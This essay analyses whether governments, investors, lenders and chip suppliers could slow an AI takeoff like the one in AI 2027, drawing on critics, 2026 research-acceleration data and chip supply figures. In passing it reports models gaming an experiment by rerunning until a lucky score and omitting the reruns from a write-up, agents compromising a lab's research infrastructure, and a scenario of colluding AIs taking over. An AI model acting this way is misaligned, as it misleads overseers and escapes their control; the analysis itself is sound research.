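To change the course of a takeoff, an outsider has to know what the lab has, act before the takeoff ends, and control something the lab can't replace. The White House meets all three conditions in AI 2027, which is largely why it is a deciding actor. Britain learns a little in August but controls nothing OpenBrain needs. TSMC controls the supply of most American AI chips, but nobody tells it what the chips are used for.

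The tests also affect one another, because an actor whose control works slowly needs to know early. If a chip company stops deliveries in October 2027, the decision has little effect by December, because OpenBrain can keep running the chips it already owns. Stopping them in 2025 would have had a large effect.

Some outsiders can affect a takeoff without knowing anything about AI. A bank that stops lending because interest rates have gone up can delay a data centre even if it doesn't know Agent-4 exists. Outsiders can also act in advance. If a law already requires labs to report dangerous models, legislators don't have to pass one during a takeoff, although someone still has to enforce it.

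### If institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs. On this view, hospitals, regulators, courts and insurers largely decide when AI takes effect, so a forecast without them leaves out the main actors.

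Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. In the race ending, Agent-5 becomes powerful because officials and companies come to trust it and hand it more and more work. If institutions adopt AI slowly, that part of the story takes much longer, however capable Agent-5 is.

But slow adoption by hospitals doesn't slow AI research inside a lab. The lab can use its own AI, check results on its own computers, and run most experiments without anyone's permission. To answer AI 2027 on speed, the "normal technology" side must therefore also argue that AI can't speed up some parts of research.

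They have since made that argument in their newsletter. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 post, argues that the usual tests cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify, while much AI research is open-ended. Its conclusion is based on two case studies, so the evidence is still limited.

In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, the two camps agreed that AI would be a normal technology until something like strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for it. They still disagree mostly about whether AI can automate its own research soon.

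Steve Newman, another critic, argued against that using Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. The AI 2027 team estimated that full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI help and about one year with it. If a tenth of the work couldn't go any faster, that tenth alone would take ten years.

Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AIs are better than the best human researchers at every research task, no human task is left to hold them back. The reply is sound if you grant the premise, but it covers only the period after that point, and Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of compute for experiments could still be very important. Compute depends on chip factories, power companies and lenders, so a shortage would give outsiders more time and something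 to withhold.

### When only one side gets better

Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a different objection in *My response to AI 2027*. He argues that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in the story while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they are. Even in the race ending, there are cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Yet in mid-2030 the AI can release a dozen engineered diseases, and humanity's defences are no better than today's.

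Buterin estimates that better air filtering and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of an airborne disease about fourfold, instant infection tests could cut it threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it by another 1.5 times. Together, these defences could cut it 18-fold, which would stop even measles from spreading. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors and filters in buildings.

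Buterin's argument would give many of the bystanders a role. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, so cities, health services and smaller countries would have about 30 months to prepare. But his argument holds only if local security forces do not all answer to the winning AI, and the AI cannot hack everyone's defences at once and does not control what everyone reads.

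The race ending doesn't meet the first condition, because the American and Chinese AIs secretly join forces and the second-strongest AI isn't on humanity's side. Buterin also concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, which is what the AI 2027 team expects a fast takeoff to produce. The objection is therefore strongest if others stay only a little behind the leader and control their own systems. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and says these arguments get stronger with longer timelines.

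### How much AI was speeding up research in late 2026

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published direct evidence on speed in *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures how often its agents finish research tasks that staff delegate to them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

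Staff also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the rise may come from better choices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The people OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgement and credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said OpenAI's coding agent had helped with key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

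The results vary a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of tasks that involved coding for inference, the running of finished models. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were well short of the superhuman coder in AI 2027. Another rise as large as the one since March would take them to 69% on the two-to-four-hour tasks by May 2027.

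A second measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

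Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that share is too high. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and the extra compute then accounts for part of the acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds progress up about 1.46 times, and doubling both speeds it up twofold. Allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share below half, and Tadepalli concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute. If Tadepalli is right, outsiders who control chips would be in a better position.

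METR's figure can be roughly translated into the terms of AI 2027, whose multiplier covers only the algorithmic half of progress. An overall rate 1.9 times the old one implies a multiplier of about 2.8 if AI caused all of the speed-up, about 2.4 if it caused 80%, and below 1.9 if it caused less than half. In the story, the multiplier is about 2 in late 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so on this one measure Anthropic was roughly on schedule. The comparison is loose, since benchmark scores on well-specified tasks may not track research progress as a whole.

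The research group Epoch AI tested the harder part of the job, inventing something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and no internet access. Epoch then compared the results with those of a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

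Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training. Sol seems to have got this gain by copying older methods. Fable 5 didn't improve on the baseline. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better, but it had evidently memorised the human paper.

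This evidence comes from one task, and the two models that attempted it without prior knowledge are no longer the newest. Still, it shows that someone has to check everything the agents submit, a slow step that OpenAI's success rates could leave out. If humans keep doing that checking, Newman's objection applies.

### How long that leaves outsiders

The speed premise now depends on whether the gains compound. At a constant multiplier of 2.8, the team's hundred years of work would take about 36 years, giving every institution in the table plenty of time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The Epoch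 result makes a smooth rise in the multiplier from 3 to 50 look less likely, but it is weak evidence about models a year from now.

The secrecy premise has held up less well. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI published data on its own acceleration in September 2026, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how the company shut down part of its training system in July after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. In AI 2027, the public hears about anything comparable only through a whistleblower. Anthropic also told prospective shareholders, in its US filing to go public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra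 thinks it already has.

Still, outsiders learned late and got few details. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but the review came out nearly four months later, on 5 November. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two, but called it plausible in a private version of the same document that the company exceeded two. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Better disclosure may not be enough, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D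 are getting harder to measure.

In AI 2027, news from August that reaches outsiders four months late arrives in December, the same month as superintelligence. Superintelligence comes 11 months after the story's multiplier reaches 3. That stretch would take about 15 months at 75% of the story's speed, and about four and a half years at a fifth of it. An outsider who always hears four months late would have seven months to act at the story's speed, 11 months at 75% of it and a little over four years at a fifth of it. Cutting the delay to one month would give that outsider over 40% more time at the story's speed, but only about 6% more at the slowest speed.

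## Investors and financial markets

If a lab has to show investors its secret models to raise money, those investors are the outsiders best placed to interrupt a takeoff. Whether investors would keep funding labs without seeing the models, as AI 2027 predicts, depends on how labs pay for compute.

### The funding loop

A lab, or the cloud company that serves it, first raises money by drawing on the profits of an existing business, selling shares or borrowing. Most of the money goes on chips, buildings and electricity. After a delay, the new compute lets the lab train a stronger model and run it for more customers. The model brings in revenue and gives people reason to believe the next one will earn far more. The lab then uses both to ask its investors for a larger sum.

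In AI 2027, OpenBrain's compute costs exceed its revenue by $5 billion in 2026. If its revenue doubled to $70 billion the next year and its compute costs tripled to $120 billion, it would have to raise $50 billion, ten times as much. The amount it needs from investors who believe in its future can therefore grow much faster than its revenue.

| Who can refuse | What they hope to get | What a refusal does | What the lab can do about it |
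|---|---|---|---|
| Private investors | A share of a very large future profit | The lab's next funding round fails or raises less | Try other investors or a tech giant |
| Lenders | Their money back, with interest | Companies that build data centres on credit stop building | Rent from a company that builds out of its own profits |
| Shareholders of the tech giants | Steadily growing profits | Share prices fall and executives come under pressure to spend less | Very little, since the lab has no say in the giant's budget |
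| Buyers of newly listed shares | The same as private investors, but with published accounts | The listing fails or raises less | Go back to private investors |

Lenders will probably pull back before shareholders do. A shareholder can accept a small chance of success if the payoff is large enough. For example, a stake with a 5% chance of becoming worth fifty times its price is worth two and a half times its price on average. A lender who charges 10% for a year, and who would lose everything in a default, needs at least a 91% chance of repayment to break even. A private demonstration of a remarkable model might persuade a shareholder, but it does much less to persuade a lender, who earns no more than the agreed interest however successful the model is.

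Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Fortune (2025) that that spring's tariffs would affect data centres most through the cost of capital. Luria reasoned that the builders had been either tech giants enjoying the best business conditions ever or "financially engineered" companies. If credit dries up, tech giants can keep building for a while, but companies that depend on borrowing can't.

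### Leicht's argument that progress slows itself

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht describes three ways that faster AI progress slows itself down. First, a lab whose product suddenly becomes popular has to hire people for marketing, legal work and reliability, and it may lose the culture that made it inventive. Leicht thinks this matters least. Second, chips that serve customers can't run experiments, and adding compute takes so long that decisions made by 2025 had mostly settled how much there would be in 2027. Third, people will want AI slowed down once it takes over work they thought only humans could do, especially if this happens quickly. Leicht notes that machines took over weaving fast enough to cause violent uprisings, while farming changed slowly enough for workers to move to the cities and find other jobs.

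All three brakes on AI research come from deploying AI widely, so a lab could try to avoid them by keeping its models in-house. Leicht argues that such a lab would run out of money. Companies and governments are currently gambling on predictions about AI, and each new investment has to be larger than the last. Labs will soon ask for sums equal to a sizable share of major countries' GDP, and Leicht expects investors to demand proof of real-world effects in return. A few secret cyberwarfare or military projects wouldn't be enough.

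Kokotajlo and colleagues agree that the three effects are real and important. They dispute only the last step, replying that private demonstrations can keep investors paying for the year or so that a takeoff lasts. The two sides mostly disagree about how much AI can speed up AI research. Leicht doubts that research engineers are the main constraint, since several second-tier labs have plenty of good ones and haven't made major advances, but concedes that readers who expect a software-driven intelligence explosion may not be persuaded.

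### The sums in AI 2027 and in 2026

AI 2027 puts "global AI capex" at $1 trillion for 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues label this figure as the cost of owning all the AI compute in use, whereas capital expenditure normally means what companies spend in a year. On the same basis, they give $200 billion for OpenBrain, five times its annual compute costs of $40 billion. If that ratio held worldwide, the $1 trillion would correspond to about $200 billion of compute costs a year.

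Spending on AI looks considerably larger than AI 2027 forecast. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cites an April 2026 CNBC report that analysts expected the big tech companies' capital spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027. That is about what AI 2027 estimates all the world's working AI compute cost in 2026. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since tech companies also buy things unrelated to AI and some of the data centres won't open for years.

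Leicht was therefore right about the scale. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, equates $90 billion a year with 0.29% of American GDP in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026). That implies a GDP of about $31 trillion, of which a trillion dollars is about 3%. CCIA also attributes 92% of America's real GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to data-centre construction. It has an interest in making the industry look indispensable, but even a much lower share would mean that the American economy depended heavily on the funding loop.

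Nobody can check AI 2027's forecast of a 30% rise in the stock market until the year ends, but its forecast that AI companies would lead was partly right by the summer. In a June broadcast, the bank Citi (2026) described AI as "driving the bus" in American shares, but energy companies were also among the leaders, and other sectors had done less well. Citi also mentioned a conflict with Iran, oil prices, inflation and interest rates, none of which appear in AI 2027's account of the year. The $35 billion revenue figure for OpenBrain is harder to check, partly because the name stands for whichever lab is leading.

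AI 2027's key figures for 2026 don't include borrowing. This omission matters more than whether the spending total is right, because $1 trillion of spending can stop for different reasons depending on whether it comes from profits or lenders. Companies that pay out of profits can keep spending as long as their older businesses do well and their executives remain convinced it is worthwhile. Borrowers also need to refinance old loans, so a bad month in the credit market can hurt them even if AI is improving on schedule.

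### Whether closed-door demonstrations could pay for a takeoff

The AI 2027 team pointed to the valuation of Safe Superintelligence, but a valuation isn't cash. If a company worth $30 billion sells a tenth of its shares, it receives $3 billion, enough for 27 days of OpenBrain's 2026 compute. To fill the $50 billion gap in the example above, a lab would need about 17 such sales in one year.

On the other hand, the lab wouldn't have to persuade many people. If the tech giants spend $1 trillion in a year, $50 billion is 5% of that, and a demonstration for the chief executives of three or four companies might be enough. The giants' shareholders would see the spending but not the model, so they would have to trust the executives. A funding crisis could therefore begin with the shareholders even if everyone who had seen the demonstration was convinced.

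The AI 2027 team's reply is stronger than they made it sound, for two reasons. First, the demonstrations have to cover only about six months, from OpenBrain's decision to hold back Agent-2 until it releases Agent-3-mini, and during that time it can presumably still sell Agent-1 and the cheaper Agent-1-mini. Second, by Leicht's own account, companies settle most of a year's compute well in advance, so if investors lost confidence in April 2027, they would mainly reduce the compute that arrives in 2028, after the takeoff is over. Companies still have to pay for electricity and rent every month, but those bills are much smaller than the cost of building.

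AI 2027 gives the reply less support where it describes OpenBrain leading the stock market's rise, which implies that the company's shares trade publicly. US rules generally bar a listed company from telling selected investors important news unless they agree to keep it secret, and those investors then can't trade on it. The lab could still sell new shares privately to investors who accept these terms, but it would have fewer potential buyers. Anthropic's 2026 filing to go public makes this a practical problem for real labs as well.

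Investors also have little reason to refuse funding after a good demonstration. Someone who has watched an AI do the work of a whole research department will usually want to buy more shares. If one frightened investor refuses, another can buy the same shares, and if they all refuse, the government might pay, since the Pentagon is already a customer in AI 2027. The reply therefore seems right about a takeoff that has already started. It does little to show that the money will last until a takeoff starts, because before then labs have less impressive models to show and investors have more time to change their minds.

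### What a funding shock does to the dates

Azeem Azhar's tariff estimate implies only a short delay when compute is growing fourfold a year. If labs keep spending as planned but everything costs 15% more, they reach any given amount of compute 1.2 months later (12 × ln(1.15) / ln(4)). At 17%, the delay is 1.4 months.

If growth in a lab's compute slows from fourfold to twofold for a year, the lab ends the year with half the compute it would have had and needs another six months at the old rate to make up the shortfall. In general, each year in which compute grows by a factor of *g* delays the lab by 12 × (1 − ln(*g*) / ln(4)) months.

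| Change | Delay in reaching a given amount of compute |
|---|---|
| Costs rise 15% and stay there | 1.2 months |
| Costs rise 17% and stay there | 1.4 months |
| Costs rise 75% and stay there | 4.8 months |
| Growth falls from fourfold to threefold for one year | 2.5 months |
| Growth falls from fourfold to twofold for one year | 6 months |
| Growth falls from fourfold to twofold for two years | 12 months |
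| Growth stops for one year | 12 months |

The 75% comes from *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, by the American think tank CSIS, which estimates that a proposed 100% tariff on semiconductors could raise the cost of AI servers by up to that much. Even a 75% increase would cause a shorter delay than a single year of halved growth. CSIS also estimates that tariffs already in place or proposed could add $75–100 billion to the cost of AI infrastructure over five years. That is about 3% of $3 trillion, or roughly a week's delay if the $3 trillion covers the same five years.

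A rise in costs sets a lab back once if its budget keeps growing at the old rate, but slower budget growth sets it back further every year, as Yitz's ruined factory does.

A rise in costs can also change budgets. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre and repays the loan over five years. It pays about $2.37 billion a year at 6% interest and about $2.64 billion at 10%, or 11% more. On its own, that increase would act like a small tariff and delay compute by less than a month. But if the data centre earns $2.5 billion a year after running costs, it makes money at 6% and loses money at 10%, so nobody would build it at the higher rate.

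CCIA's estimate seems to include a similar effect. CCIA calculates that applying the 25% semiconductor tariff to data centres would add 15.6% to construction costs, and that companies would relocate, cancel or delay about 20% of the building planned in the US for 2026–2030. If companies had kept to their budgets, they would have built only about 13.5% less, so some must also be cutting spending. A 20% loss would delay compute by about two months, though less worldwide, since relocated data centres would still be built. The larger danger is that lenders see the cancellations, conclude that demand is weakening and lend less the following year, so that the rise in costs leads to slower growth.

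A year of halved compute growth, which delays compute by six months, would probably delay a takeoff by three to six months. The delay would be only about three months if the algorithmic half of AI progress continued at the same speed. But algorithmic research needs compute for experiments, and in Tadepalli's model, halving a lab's research compute cuts the speed of its software progress by 27%.

A delay of that size could also affect the ending. In August 2027, OpenBrain has only twice DeepCent's compute. If an American credit crunch had halved the growth of OpenBrain's compute for one year while Beijing kept paying for DeepCent, the two labs would have equal compute. This assumes that the fourfold rate, which describes the largest training runs, also applies to a lab's total compute. If OpenBrain had no lead, the committee would find it even harder to vote for a slowdown, although both countries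 might also be keener on a treaty. A funding shock could therefore delay events and make the race ending more likely.

### Scenarios in which markets matter more

The loss of private funding in the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario matters much more than a tariff does in AI 2027 because it lowers the growth rate of compute. Even at its starting rate, Plateau would need about 4.1 years to match three years of compute growth in Take-off, a delay of 13 months. Disappointing returns are enough to make Plateau's investors withdraw, even if they never see a secret model or judge whether it is dangerous.

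"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" (Citrini, 2026) gives markets an even larger role. Citrini, a small investment research firm, wrote the essay with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028 and calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, coding agents become good enough in late 2025 for companies to threaten to write their own software instead of buying it. Software companies have to cut prices, so they lay off staff and spend part of the savings on AI, and businesses in other industries do the same. People who lose well-paid jobs spend less, which weakens more companies, and those companies also turn to AI to protect their profits.

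The losses reach the financial system through private credit, loans made by investment funds instead of banks. By Citrini's figures, private credit grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to more than $2.5 trillion in 2026. Many of the loans went to software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027, the customer-service software company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and its lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar. Funds like these were supposed to be safe because investors couldn't suddenly withdraw their money, but much of that money turns out to be household savings held through life insurers. The stock market crashes in November 2027. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak.

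Even so, AI development doesn't slow down. Nvidia keeps reporting record revenue, TSMC's factories run at more than 95% of capacity, and the largest cloud companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres. Citrini attributes this to customers paying for AI with money they used to spend on wages. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its combined spending on the two has fallen by 14%, even though its AI budget has quadrupled.

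Citrini and AI 2027 both conclude that AI funding continues, but for different reasons. In Citrini's scenario, a crash changes little because the money comes from customers, whereas in Yitz's rival story a crash stops OpenBrain's data-centre purchase because the money was coming from investors. If labs and cloud companies can fund themselves from sales, investors lose most of their influence over the timeline.

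Wage savings can't support fast growth in AI sales for long. In Citrini's example, the company cuts its wage bill by $30 million and puts half of that into AI. If it kept doing this until it had no employees left, its AI budget would reach $55 million, less than three times what it is already spending. After that, growth would have to come from new customers, in an economy where consumers are poorer. The cloud companies also have to pay for data centres before they earn anything from them, and it seems unlikely that a credit crisis severe enough to sink Zendesk's lenders would leave all of the cloud companies' funding untouched.

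Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, argued that Citrini's essay ignored macroeconomic fundamentals (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* accepted Citrini's premise that AI would keep improving but described a future in which this turns out well for the economy. Markets could react to the same AI capabilities in very different ways, so specifying the capabilities in a scenario doesn't determine what investors will do.

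### Forecasts as part of the loop

Citrini published its essay on Sunday, 22 February 2026. The next day the Dow Jones index fell 822 points. The S&P 500 lost about 1%, while DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express, which all do badly in the story, lost 6.6%, 5.8% and 7.2%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described that week's dip as possibly the first to be partly due to a self-published work of fiction. The gap between those three companies and the index is large enough that the essay probably had some effect. This is weak evidence that a scenario could slow AI, though, because a fall in DoorDash's shares doesn't make data centres harder to finance and might even encourage investors to move money into AI companies.

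Scenarios can also attract money. SE Gyges argues that most of AI 2027's shaky assumptions would be worth at least a hundred billion dollars to OpenAI if they were true. In the scenario, OpenBrain's lead grows until its American rivals can't catch up, and in one ending it gets their chips. Gyges reads this as a variation on OpenAI's business plan and says it works as a pitch to investors. Gyges doesn't claim this was deliberate, but argues that people who spend years inside a company with such strong financial incentives can become too immersed in its story to see past it.

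A commenter replied that AI 2027 explicitly denies trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and expresses hope that its story won't come true, and that Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, left OpenAI over safety. Gyges answered that leaving over safety shows serious disagreement on one point but doesn't show that someone has dropped the company's other assumptions.

That answer is fair, but some of the assumptions predate Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI. Gyges doubts that Kokotajlo held such specific views before joining in 2022, yet the predictions about training runs and export controls date from 2021. The criticism also doesn't show that any assumption is false, since a claim that is convenient for a company can still be true. And a sales pitch would be unlikely to include the race ending, in which every shareholder dies.

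Gyges's point does apply to the belief that the funding loop depends on. Almost a million people visited AI 2027's website in its first few weeks, and an investor could ignore the warnings and remember only that the leading lab wins. If that happened often enough, the scenario would help fund the race it describes. AI 2027 also leaves out investors who refuse to fund the labs, as an investor pitch would, but the team's method of picking the most likely next step explains that omission equally well.

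## Chip suppliers

A lab that has raised money still has to turn it into compute, and only a few companies can make the chips. Unlike investors, some of these companies can't be replaced.

### Who can refuse at each step

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes a chip's path from design to data centre. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei designs it. TSMC makes the logic dies, the parts that do the calculations, on silicon wafers. The finest features need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic dies. TSMC then joins the memory to the logic dies, a step called advanced packaging.

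| Step | Who does it | Share | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | All EUV machines | Chip factories can't expand, but existing ones keep running |
| Logic dies | TSMC | About 90% of advanced capacity | Most AI chip production stops |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix about 60%, the others most of the rest | Buyers turn to the other two, which have also sold out |
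| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia over 66% of AI compute | Labs switch to another designer's chips |
| Ownership of finished chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of AI compute | Labs lose rented compute at once |

Most of these shares are Epoch AI's estimates. The SK Hynix figure comes from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), the chip supplement to AI 2027. A lab that switches chip designers still depends on TSMC, which makes close to 99% of the wafers for the top ten companies' custom AI server chips, according to Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2025).

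A chip factory takes two to three years to build, as TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 (TechSoda, *TSMC Q1 Earnings*). TSMC planned to open new 3-nanometre factories, the kind that Nvidia's newest chips need, in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half and in Japan in 2028. A factory that TSMC approved in December 2026 would open in late 2028 at the earliest. Suppliers can slow AI down within months by delivering less, but they need years to speed it up because they have to build new factories first.

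### The smooth curve in AI 2027

Dean measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. He forecasts that the world's stock will grow from 10 million units in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. He expects chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to make 1.65 times as many.

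The forecast's 1.65 figure depends on what suppliers choose to build. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix projected similar growth in demand for its memory. Dean expected both companies to exceed their plans and double output each year, then lowered that estimate somewhat because the parts are getting harder to make. The forecast includes the suppliers only as a growth rate. It does not depict anyone at TSMC or SK Hynix looking at the orders and deciding that such a steep boom won't last.

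OpenBrain's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year, faster than the world's, because its share of the total rises from about 5% to between 15% and 20%. Over the whole period its compute grows 40-fold. Growth in the world stock accounts for a factor of ten, and OpenBrain's larger share for a factor of four. If its share had stayed the same, OpenBrain would have a quarter of the forecast compute by December 2027, which would put it about 14 months behind the forecast. Dean attributes the rising share to growing revenue and to investors such as Microsoft building more. This is reasonable, but it requires several large companies to keep preferring one customer.

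Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a mid-2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, also draws heavily on Dean's forecast for its estimates of global compute up to 2031.

Dean does expect factories to hold AI back eventually. He thinks a wafer shortage will cut growth in chip output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, but in the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence already exists by then.

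### What new chips add during a takeoff

One reason to leave chip suppliers out of AI 2027's decisive year is that, by the scenario's own figures, new chips account for about 9% of AI progress in June 2027. Algorithmic progress, normally half of the total, is multiplied by 10 and contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5. Compute still grows at its normal speed and contributes 0.5, out of a total of 5.5.

| Date | Multiplier | Overall pace | Share from new chips | Slowdown if deliveries stop after March 2027 |
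|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 40% | |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | 25% | |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 | 9% | 19% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 | 4% | 25% |
| October 2027 | 50 | 25.5 | 2% | 30% |

On the fourth column alone, suppliers matter most before the takeoff and hardly at all by the end of it.

Algorithmic research also depends on chips. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, thinking about 50 times as fast as humans. They speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold because the company is ["heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments"](Kokotajlo and colleagues).

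Dean has OpenBrain shift its chips to match. Experiments take 6% of its compute in 2026 and 35% in late 2027, while its total compute rises from an average of 4 million H100-equivalents to 15 million. Compute for experiments therefore grows about 22-fold. New chips account for less than a fourfold rise, and the rest comes from moving chips away from training and customers, which OpenBrain can do without a supplier's consent.

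Suppose a refusal stopped every delivery at the end of March 2027 and OpenBrain stayed at 7 million units. In Tadepalli's model, the multiplier in October would be about 35 instead of 50. The overall pace would be 30% slower, compared with 2% in the fourth column, but superintelligence would arrive only about six weeks late. If research speed were strictly proportional to compute for experiments, the delay would be about four months. Both delay estimates are probably a little low, since a late AI model also delays the next one.

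A refusal by chip suppliers has a much larger effect if it comes earlier. If compute had stopped growing for all of 2026, OpenBrain would have started its takeoff year with 12 months' less compute growth, when chips still accounted for a quarter to two-fifths of its progress.

### Whether real compute followed the curve

| | AI 2027 | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
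| Yearly growth in new capacity | 2.2- to 2.4-fold | About 2.5-fold since 2024 |
| Leading lab, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| China's share | 12% | About 10% |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the estimates for the stock and for OpenAI, and its *AI chips* gives the other two. Dean's supplementary spreadsheet implies only about 1.6 million units for the leading lab at that time, so the estimate for OpenAI is below the story's figure but about equal to the spreadsheet's.

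Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, adding about 13 million units. If additions grew another 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock would reach about 53 million by the end of the year, against 40 million in the scenario. Real compute would then be nearly four months ahead of the scenario. That lead is within the margin of error, because most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Growth may also have slowed further since 2024, though Epoch AI doesn't find the slowdown statistically significant.

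Chip suppliers have so far kept up with the AI 2027 scenario, but AI progress has not. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run, while quantitative measures as a whole moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. A lack of chips was therefore not the main reason AI progress fell behind the scenario in 2025.

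### What the suppliers decided

TSMC's most important decision has been how much to build. In January 2026 it raised its forecast for growth in AI accelerator revenue to the mid-to-high 50s per cent a year through 2029 (Bajarin 2026, *The Reordering To AI/HPC*). If chips get 1.35 times as efficient each year and prices stay steady, that revenue growth implies that compute will grow roughly 2.1-fold a year. This is slightly slower than Dean's curve and about half the fourfold growth OpenAI has been getting.

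Demand exceeded TSMC's plans. In June, Wei told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In December, Wei said in front of the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials that TSMC had no extra wafers to offer. Wei blamed a shortage of those companies' chipmaking tools (Shilov, 2026, *'Remember his face'*). TSMC has an interest in blaming the toolmakers, since it also chose how early to order. But ASML did have €38.8 billion of unfilled orders at the end of 2025, and it warned in October that its planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026), from the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu.

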